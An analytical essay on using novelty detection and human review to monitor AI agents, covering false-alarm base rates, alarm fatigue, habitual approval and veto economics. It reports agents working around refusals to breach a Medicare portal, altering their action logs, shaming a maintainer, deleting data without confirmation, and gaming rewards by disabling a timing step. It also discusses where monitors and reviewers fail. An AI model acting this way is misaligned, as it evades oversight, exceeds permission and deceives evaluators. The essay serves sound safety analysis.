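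Harm can also come from a combination of agents. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that none of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face breach looked suspicious individually, and that the danger emerged only in the group. This is probably an overstatement, because the same article reports that roughly a fifth of the agents tried to alter the logs of their actions, which should look suspicious even in a single agent.

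### Harm that is already in the record

Suppose a bug in the server agent's restart command makes each restart write customers' passwords to a file that every employee can read. Restarts are the agent's most common action, at 3,000 a day, so a novelty detector trained on its logs would treat the leaks as normal. If a programmer then fixed the bug, the detector might flag the first restarts that didn't leak passwords.

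In this example the harm has been happening all along, but nobody has recognized it, though anyone who read the record would see it at once. A novelty score can't use this evidence because it only measures how much new behavior differs from old. Gates and Taylor raised the same objection to training detectors on live network traffic, which already contained attacks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. If OpenAI had used logs from the weeks before the breach as a baseline without first removing the runs where this happened, the baseline would have included the behavior that a safety check most needed to flag.

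How much a few bad runs in the detector's record matter depends on how it computes novelty. If the score is based on probability, a few bad runs among millions will hardly change it. But if the score is the distance to the nearest stored example, one bad run is enough to make a repetition look familiar. This second type of detector needs a record with almost no bad runs, and removing them requires some other way to recognize harm.

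### A scope that widens gradually

In January, the server agent reads the sign-in logs to count failed log-ins. In February, it starts unlocking accounts whose owners have mistyped their passwords. By March it is resetting passwords, and in April it changes who can log in to the payroll system, although nobody ever decided that it should control that access. Each new task is a small extension of the one before, so a baseline that adapts to recent behavior will come to treat them all as normal.

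Arora warns that an agent can end up doing far more than anyone approved as it gains access to more tools and systems, even though nothing dramatic happens at any one moment.

An agent can also widen its scope within one task. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI was running the model for internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards of its public models.

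Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file.

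OpenAI identified the breach by August 12, in a review of "billions" of agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later.

Officials described the agent as working around a refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

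The accounts differ on several details. In its statement, as reported by A News, OpenAI mentions difficulty obtaining the information, which is vaguer than an explicit refusal. OpenAI also lists credentials among the things the model accessed, although its September 10 email had reported no evidence of this. Marles called the agent's contact with three other government bodies "entirely normal", but one of them was the institute where it had already tried to get non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, and Marles described the overall impact as relatively minor.

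Arora argues that a monitoring system should have treated "was denied access, then tried a different way again" as a warning sign and not as "routine background noise". He is probably right, but a novelty score could easily treat it as background noise because agents run into obstacles all the time. Suppose the server agent gets 500 error messages a day and tries another way after 400 of them, usually because a file has moved or a connection has failed. Trying again then makes up 4% of its actions, so it looks ordinary.

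A check that uses Arora's warning sign must distinguish a refusal from a malfunction. An agent that gets "page not found" has good reason to look elsewhere, but one that gets "you may not see this" has reason to stop. The distinction depends on what the agent is allowed to do, not on how often it has done it. Arora similarly argues that a monitoring system is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organizations never specify one.

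The Medicare breach was only partly gradual. Looking for another source was ordinary, but making a government server carry out instructions was a large step for an agent that was supposed to look up statistics. A detector that compared the task with other statistical research would probably have flagged that step. One that used all of OpenAI's internal tests as its reference might not have, since hacking is the assigned task in some of those tests.

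### When a harmful action is plainly unusual

Some harmful behavior is obviously strange. Zenity Labs, which researches the security of AI agents, describes a coding agent that offered a contribution to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote an article shaming him. As in the PocketOS and mailbox cases, no outside attacker had manipulated the agent. Zenity suspects that a user had given it a bold personality, which it tried to maintain.

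Coding agents regularly have their contributions rejected, and they normally respond by revising the code or giving up. Publishing an attack on the person who rejected the code is very different from either, so a check on the whole trajectory would have had a good chance of flagging it in advance. A check that recorded only that the agent had published some text would have been less likely to flag it, because an agent that often writes posts about its work does that too.

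The agent's behavior was both unusual and harmful because it had stopped working on the code and started targeting a person. In the PocketOS case, the harm came from what happened to be on one volume. A novelty score is more likely to detect a change in the agent's goal than a mistake about the object it is working on.

### Is harm always novel at some level?

A defender of novelty detection could reply that all these harmful actions were novel in some respect, and that the checks were applied at the wrong level. Presumably, PocketOS had never lost its live database before, and Yue's agent had never deleted hundreds of emails without asking.

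Dangerous actions that look ordinary are still new in some respect, but so are harmless ones. An agent can delete a particular volume only once, so every deletion is the first of its kind if the description includes the volume's identifier. Anyone who searches for a novel feature after an accident will find one. Such a feature is useful for detecting danger only if a designer could have chosen it beforehand, a novelty check could have measured it before the damage, and harmless actions seldom have it.

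The mailbox case passes this test. The user had told the agent to confirm before acting, so a designer could easily have recorded whether a confirmation came before each deletion. If one always did in the test inbox, the first deletion without one would have been a new sequence, and a check could have stopped it before any email was lost. If Yue's explanation is correct, the size of the inbox would have been an even earlier warning, because the test inbox hadn't covered those conditions.

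The PocketOS case is less clear. The agent took a token from an unrelated file, which a check could have noticed before the deletion. But Zenity cites searching for keys after a log-in problem as a typical example of how coding agents get around obstacles, so this may not have been very unusual. A better feature to check for is that a task in staging was about to change the live system. That should rarely happen, and a designer could think of it without having seen this accident. The check would still need to know which volumes were live.

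In other cases, the reply only restates the harm. "The company had never lost its database before" describes the result, which is visible only after the deletion. To predict that result, a check would need the information that the volume contained the live data and the backups. That information would be enough to identify the deletion as dangerous without looking at any past actions.

The three-step maintenance task falls in between. A record of how many good backups existed after each task would show that zero was unprecedented. But a designer who thought to count them would presumably also know that zero was too few and could forbid it, so the history would add little. If the company had often gone without a good backup and been lucky, the record would show that zero was normal.

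A novelty check would miss the password leak even if it recorded whether each restart exposed passwords, because every restart did. The leak would look new only when compared with a record from before the fault.

### Looking inside the model

Even when the commands look ordinary, the model's internal activity might look different before it does something harmful. Zenity Labs tested several detectors based on this idea, though the detectors looked for signs of misbehavior directly instead of measuring novelty.

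One detector used the difference in internal activity between a normal model and one trained to misbehave. It distinguished the two models perfectly on the kind of data used to build it. But it didn't react when the normal model misbehaved under pressure, so it had apparently learned to detect which model was running rather than what the model was about to do.

In another experiment, Zenity gave a model the opening of a harmful answer to a medical, legal or security question and tried to predict whether it would continue or correct itself. Always guessing that it would correct itself was right about 76% of the time. The best detector was right only about 5 percentage points more often. When Zenity trained the detector on one subject and tested it on another, it had no useful effect for five of the six pairs of subjects.

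Zenity also measured signs of "desperation" in a model that was deciding whether to blackmail someone. These signs increased as the situation got worse but didn't predict the outcome. Two transcripts that were identical for their first 12,704 tokens produced the same internal activity up to that point, although one later escalated and the other didn't.

Zenity concludes that detectors can identify harm before an action only on data similar to their training data. Zenity sells security for agents, and this conclusion favors detectors built separately for each customer, which is a reason for caution. Some of the experiments also used written advice instead of an agent's actions. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect that internal activity will reliably reveal harms that the commands don't.

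### What a lower threshold would catch

Lowering the threshold can help a check catch harmful actions that are somewhat unusual but not unusual enough to exceed the current threshold. For instance, if a check on Yue's inbox counted deletions per minute, lowering the limit from 100 to 20 would stop the agent after 20 deletions instead of 100.

Novelty detection can also catch some gradual changes. A threshold of 25% above the average of the previous thirty days would flag deletions that grow by 2% a day, along with many ordinary busy days. But if deletions grew by 0.5% a day, each day's total would be only about 8% above that average, and deletions would still increase sixfold in a year. A threshold low enough to catch that growth would also flag much normal variation.

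No threshold can separate two actions that have the same score. Suppose the server agent deletes 50 test volumes a day, and one day it deletes a live one instead. If the check records only that the agent deleted a volume, all the deletions are equally novel, so any threshold that flags the bad one also flags the others. The same is true of the three maintenance steps if the check doesn't record how many backups are left. Catching these actions requires better information about the object or the state of the system.

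Harmful actions that are common in the record are a worse problem for novelty scoring. The faulty restarts are the server agent's most common action, so a score based on frequency gives them the lowest novelty. A threshold low enough to flag them would flag all 10,000 of the agent's daily actions.

Finally, a threshold has no effect on actions that the check doesn't cover. METR lists this among the ways a monitor can fail, according to The Indian Express. A check that covers a coding agent's changes to files but not its requests to a cloud provider would not have scored the PocketOS deletion.

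## What false alarms do to human reviewers

A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms, which someone has to review. If a person reviews the flagged actions, the share of harmful actions stopped is the share the detector flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer recognizes as harmful. If the detector flags 80% of harmful actions and the reviewer lets half of those through, the system stops only 40%.

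### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000, with an earlier version in 1999) calculates how rare false alarms must be for an intrusion detector to be useful. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and guess something closer to 99%.

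Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each one affects ten records, so the probability that a given record belongs to an intrusion is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. Writing *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)].

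His main results are:

| False-alarm rate | Intrusions detected | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

If ten records count as one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day. The lower false-alarm rate produces one false alarm a day, and the higher rate produces a hundred. Precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision by only 8 percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in false alarms brings it close to zero.

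Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate in intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He believed that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms from such a device even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This would make low precision a problem separate from the workload.

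Axelsson compared his target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. All the anomaly detectors, which came from a single study, had rates at least ten times the target. Some other detectors came close to it, but he wasn't sure they would do as well in real use. His base rates were guesses, and he acknowledged that an impostor who used a stolen account for a long time might leave many more than ten suspicious records.

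### From one agent to a hundred

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check an alarm. The server agent's detector flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 101 alarms a day. Checking them takes about 17 hours, more than two full-time jobs. The detector catches an average of 0.8 harmful actions a day, so reviewers work about 21 hours for each one caught.

The 21 hours of review may still be worth the money. At $50 an hour, they cost $1,050, which is cheap if the average harmful action would do $100,000 of damage and the reviewer reliably recognizes it. If the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.008%, half the alarms would be correct, and the reviewer would get only 1.6 alarms a day, or 16 minutes of work.

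The workload grows in proportion to the number of agents:

| Agents | Alarms a day | Correct alarms | Hours of work at ten minutes each | Time per alarm for one person working eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.8 | 17 | 4.8 minutes |
| 10 | 1,008 | 8 | 168 | 29 seconds |
| 100 | 10,079 | 80 | 1,680 | 2.9 seconds |

Precision is 0.8% in every row, so adding agents doesn't make any single alarm less informative. But a company with a hundred agents needs 210 full-time reviewers, and a single reviewer would barely have time to read the alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, a hundred agents would raise 160 alarms a day, which would take 27 hours to review.

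False alarms can also arrive all at once. A model update that caused 3,000 false alarms a day for one agent would cause 300,000 a day across a hundred agents running on the same model.

### What companies report

Snowflake, a data-storage and analysis company, has published one of the few detailed counts of alarms about AI agents. In 2026, Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions from its own internal data that its detector had flagged:

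| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flags were confirmed. If all 28 uncertain sessions were real detections, the figure would be 8%. Most of the flagged work was legitimate but resembled an attack. It included defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. To tell the difference, reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorization and the outcome.

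Snowflake is describing its own product, and it warns against reading the figures as the detector's accuracy in normal use. It reviewed only flagged sessions, so the count leaves out any harmful sessions the detector missed. The detector also looks for dangerous activity, mainly people using agents for cyberattacks, rather than novelty alone. Still, if about 92% of its alarms are false, I wouldn't expect a detector aimed only at novelty to do much better on the same work.

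For a report published in November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behavior-monitoring security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organizations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behavior. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines.

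Just over half said it typically took at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. This covers all kinds of anomalies, including those caused by people, and most false alarms presumably need no repairs, but it still suggests that ten minutes per alarm could be optimistic. One security chief described how hard it is to trace an agent that existed for only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

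The survey measures opinions, and Abnormal AI benefits if companies think they need better baselines. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from software identities than from people.

### Missing what is rare

A reviewer may approve a harmful action because their attention has drifted, approving has become a habit, or they have no time to check. Adding reviewers would solve a shortage of time, but it wouldn't necessarily help reviewers who have stopped paying attention.

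The best evidence about attention comes from experiments in which people search images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

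Harmful actions make up 0.8% of the server agent's alarms, which is close to the rate in the rarer condition. If the reviewer missed 30% of the flagged harmful actions, the detector and reviewer together would stop 56% of all harmful actions instead of 80%. This is only a rough estimate, because judging a command is different from finding a tool in a picture.

People do even worse with targets that hardly ever appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searches came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a particular problem for novelty detection, because one of its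 main purposes is to catch kinds of harm that have never happened before. The reviewer would have to recognize something even rarer than the rarest items in the game, without a list of what to look for.

Boredom seems to be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for the letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. The minds of those with rare targets wandered more often, and this accounted for most of the extra misses in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect.

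Some misses come from habit rather than inattention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always answer "absent" can get used to that response and sometimes give it too quickly. It also reports that rarity affects even trained radiologists and airport security officers.

Planting harmful-looking alarms among the real ones might keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tested several remedies in a later study, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. Those bursts also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people check each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success with planted targets and feedback.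 But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, and a company can't plant examples of a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive-care nurses have dealt with frequent false alarms for decades. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients in five intensive-care units over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, and audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day.

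Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even correct alarms often required no action. Excluding one unusual patient, there were 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. Of these episodes, 156 (93%) were too short to need treatment, and the other 12 were life-threatening.

Alarm fatigue means that people become less sensitive to alarms after hearing too many, especially false or irrelevant ones. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The study counted alarms and checked their accuracy, but it didn't measure how many real emergencies nurses missed, or whether they missed more when there were more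 false alarms.

About 11% of the heart-rhythm alarms were correct, compared with 0.8% of the server agent's. If nurses become less sensitive to alarms that are correct 11% of the time, even though they know a patient's life may be at stake, the people reviewing the server agent's alarms probably will too.

### Approving out of habit

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People who answer these requests are in a similar position to people who review novelty alarms, since nearly all of the requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

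Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's coding session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people approve more automatically as requests pile up. It might also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click without reading get through more requests. Testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of their mistakes. They may have already been in the habit of approving automatically, or cared less because they were working in a test environment and not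 on their own projects. Anthropic was also comparing people with a product it wanted customers to use.

If the server agent's reviewer recognized 13.6% of harmful actions, the detector and reviewer together would stop about 11% of them, or 4% if the reviewer recognized 5%.

Habits can also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

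Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, been overloaded, or slipped into approving by habit. They favor habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. However, an approval rate of 37% is far from automatic, and better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

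Being careful about code doesn't seem to make people careful about an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any.

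These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show how many approvals were mistakes. But they make it doubtful that telling people about the risks would be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. So a company could be badly mistaken if it took a long run of approvals as evidence that its agent was safe.

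### Too little time, or too little information

Some people turn permission requests off instead of answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

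A user with 300 requests to answer and a deadline may know that some could be dangerous but decide that checking them isn't worth the time. This is a deliberate choice, unlike drifting attention. The server agent's reviewer would face the same choice with 2.9 seconds per alarm.

In 31 of the 290 reports, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time would approve this command if the request showed nothing else. A novelty score alone gives a reviewer just as little information. The reports cover only things that went wrong, so they can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

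### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to flag only the most unusual actions. How many harmful actions this misses depends on how much their novelty scores differ from those of harmless actions.

Suppose the server agent's novelty scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for harmful ones. To flag 1% of harmless actions and 80% of harmful ones at the same threshold, the curves must be about 3.2 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold then has these effects:

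| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Harmful actions flagged | Precision | Work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80% | 0.8% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 53% | 5% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.0016% | 0.16 | 16% | 50% | 3 minutes |

On these assumptions, a company that wants half its alarms to be correct has to leave 84% of harmful actions unflagged. But the middle row may be better than the first. If reviewers recognized only 13.6% of the harmful actions among 101 alarms a day, the system would stop 11% of harm. With 10 or 11 alarms a day, it would stop more if reviewers recognized at least 21%. A less sensitive detector can therefore prevent more harm if reviewers recognize a larger share of the harmful actions it flags.

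Hospitals can sometimes reduce alarms with far fewer drawbacks by adjusting thresholds for each patient. One patient studied by Drew and colleagues had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the standard alarm went off above 130. That alarm and repeated alarms for the irregular rhythm went off an average of 211 times an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training in alarm management, including individual settings, reduced alarm fatigue and false alarms.

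A company could set a separate threshold for each agent in the same way. It would have to be sure that each agent's usual behavior was safe, because otherwise an agent that leaked passwords every day would get a very tolerant threshold.

### Grouping similar alarms

A reviewer can deal with many alarms together if they have the same cause. In Drew and colleagues' study, one patient produced 45% of the heart-rhythm alarms that nurse scientists judged. A single technical fix might have removed thousands of alarms, because the patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven available recordings and the monitor wrongly registered it as missing beats.

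Grouping would help most after a change that affects all the agents at once. When a new model makes every server agent check the disk before restarting, reviewers could decide once whether the check is safe instead of handling 300,000 separate alarms.

Grouping alarms is risky because one answer can then cover actions that differ in an important way. Suppose a hundred alarms are about deleting storage volumes, and 99 of the volumes hold test data while one holds the customer database. A reviewer who looks at three examples before approving the group will probably miss the database and approve its deletion. Grouping by the type of data at risk would prevent this if the system knew what each volume held.

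Users of coding agents already approve requests in groups by choosing options such as "don't ask again". Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A rule that broad saves the user time, but it also lets harmful commands run without review.

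### Ranking alarms by severity

Ranking alarms lets people spend their time on the problems that could do the most damage, and hospital staff appear to do this. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Additional alarms mainly delayed responses to the less serious ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the response to a high-severity alarm, but only about five to add a second to the response to a low-severity one.

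Alarms labeled severe can also be false. In Drew and colleagues' study, 67% of the alarms for asystole (a stopped heart) were false. A ranked list could still have mostly false alarms at the top.

A novelty score also can't rank actions by severity. An agent's first use of a new color in a chart may be more novel than its fiftieth deletion of a storage volume, so a reviewer who starts with the most novel actions could spend time on harmless ones first. Ranking by severity requires an estimate of the possible harm, which depends partly on whether the action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests state this and give stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. This seems sensible and would also make the requests more informative, but it adds a second measure that estimates danger directly.

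### Letting a model review first

A language model doesn't get bored, and it can check thousands of alarms before a person sees any of them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. But constant attention is only useful if the model's judgment is good.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on security logs from Linux and Windows computers. The benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some with only harmless activity. In one task the models had to decide whether an alert was a real attack. Anand and colleagues split long logs into chunks and tested the models on recordings from their own laboratory and on a public data set. With the logs in a condensed form, the results were:

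| Model | Attacks found, laboratory | Harmless chunks flagged, laboratory | Attacks found, public data | Harmless chunks flagged, public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 5 of 5 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 86% | 5 of 5 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 86% | 5 of 5 | 79% |

The perfect scores for finding attacks are less impressive than they look. A model got credit for finding an attack if it flagged any chunk of the scenario containing it, so a model that flagged 80% of chunks would find most attacks by chance. The detection rates are also very uncertain because each set had only five attacks.

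If a model removed 92% of the server agent's false alarms and kept every correct one, the reviewer would have about nine alarms a day instead of 101. Reviewing them would take an hour and a half, and 9% would be correct. If the model removed only 20% of the false alarms, about 81 alarms a day would remain. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The reasons for the models' mistakes are more worrying for novelty detection. Anand and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models were very sensitive to odd names of files and other objects, and to high volumes of activity. A novelty detector is likely to flag the same things. A model that shares the detector's weaknesses would tend to confirm its false alarms, so the model would reduce reviewers' workload by less than its error rate on ordinary logs suggests. Anand and colleagues partly tested for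 this by including five harmless scenarios that another detector had wrongly flagged, but the rates in the table combine these scenarios with other harmless activity.

The models in this benchmark also had only the logs to work with. Snowflake's reviewers cleared most of their 561 false alarms by checking what someone had asked the agent to do and whether that person had the authority to ask for it. A model without that information mostly has to judge an action by how strange it looks.

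## What is lost when unusual actions are vetoed

Blocking every flagged action would let a company avoid reviewing alarms, but it would also block many harmless actions. Some of those are valuable because nobody has taken them before.

### Move 37 and the burning boat

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game went against what Go players learn. Fan Hui, a professional player, says on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. According to *AlphaGo*, a page by its developer DeepMind, the move helped the program win the game.

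A rule against moves that a human player would choose less than one time in a thousand would have blocked AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. It would also have blocked Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which DeepMind considers just as unlikely and which helped him win his only game of the match.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

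Language models now do similar things. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled a step the system needed to measure running time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. People who attempted METR's tasks could also earn money from a high score, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in this way.

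A novelty score based on human behavior would probably be high for the Go move, the boat's circles and o3's program. None of them did serious damage, and METR calls the cheating it saw relatively benign. But of the three, only the Go move gave the system's developers or evaluators what they wanted.

Limits on how far an agent may depart from a base policy have the same problem. If human players were the base policy, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would play move 37 at most 1% of the time, even if it correctly ranked the move as best. Always playing move 37 in that position would use 9.2 nats of a KL budget. The agent that played a silent teacher used nearly all of a 10-nat budget, so a limit small enough to prevent this behavior would probably also have ruled out move 37.

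### Why the same search finds both

An optimizer tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well on its objective. It may find a good strategy that people have overlooked, or one that people never considered because it defeats the purpose of the task.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put AlphaGo's move 37 on a spectrum with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. They write that they have no objective way to distinguish good surprises from bad ones, but they attribute the difference between these two to the goal each system was given. In Go, the goal is to win, so any legal way to win is welcome, whereas the height of the block's bottom face was only a substitute for what the designers wanted.

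A more capable optimizer may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the objective can matter more as agents improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. The training increased the rate at which they exploited flaws in their tasks by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 43% in tasks without coding and 301% in coding tasks. This is partly because some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to cheat. For example, they struggled to make any progress on a data-entry task in which a later model might invent a summary of a missing article.

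To tell good surprises from bad ones, a check would have to consider more than how surprising they are. METR used unusually high scores as one way to find cheating, then had people read the flagged runs, because most of them were innocent. The readers often needed specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimization from a trick. In a comparison on runs by an older model, checking for unusually high scores found three cases of cheating and a language model that read the runs found four, with only two cases found by both.

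### When blocking is worth it

Suppose a flagged action has probability *p* of being harmful. If it is harmful, running it loses *H* dollars, and if it is harmless, running it gains *V* dollars. The expected gain from running it is

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *H*.

Blocking the action gains nothing and loses nothing, so a company should block it when this expression is negative, which happens when

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

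For the server agent, the probability of harm is about 0.8% for a flagged action and 0.002% for an unflagged one. If a harmless action is worth $100 on average, the decision depends on the harm as follows:

| Harm from a harmful action | Block if *p* is above | Flagged action | Unflagged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9% | Run | Run |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | Block | Run |
| $10 million | 0.001% | Block | Block |

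The alarm changes the decision only if a harmful action would cost between about $12,500 and $5 million. Below that range, every action is worth running, even if it's flagged, and above it none are. The detector misses an average of 0.2 harmful actions a day. At $10 million each, these would cost an average of $2 million a day, while the harmless unflagged actions would earn about $990,000.

Within this range, a veto can be justified even when more than 99% of the actions it blocks are harmless. If a harmful action costs $100,000, blocking flagged actions prevents $80,000 of damage each day and gives up about $10,000 in benefits. Low precision alone therefore doesn't rule out a veto, because precision only has to exceed *V* / (*V* + *H*), which can be very small.

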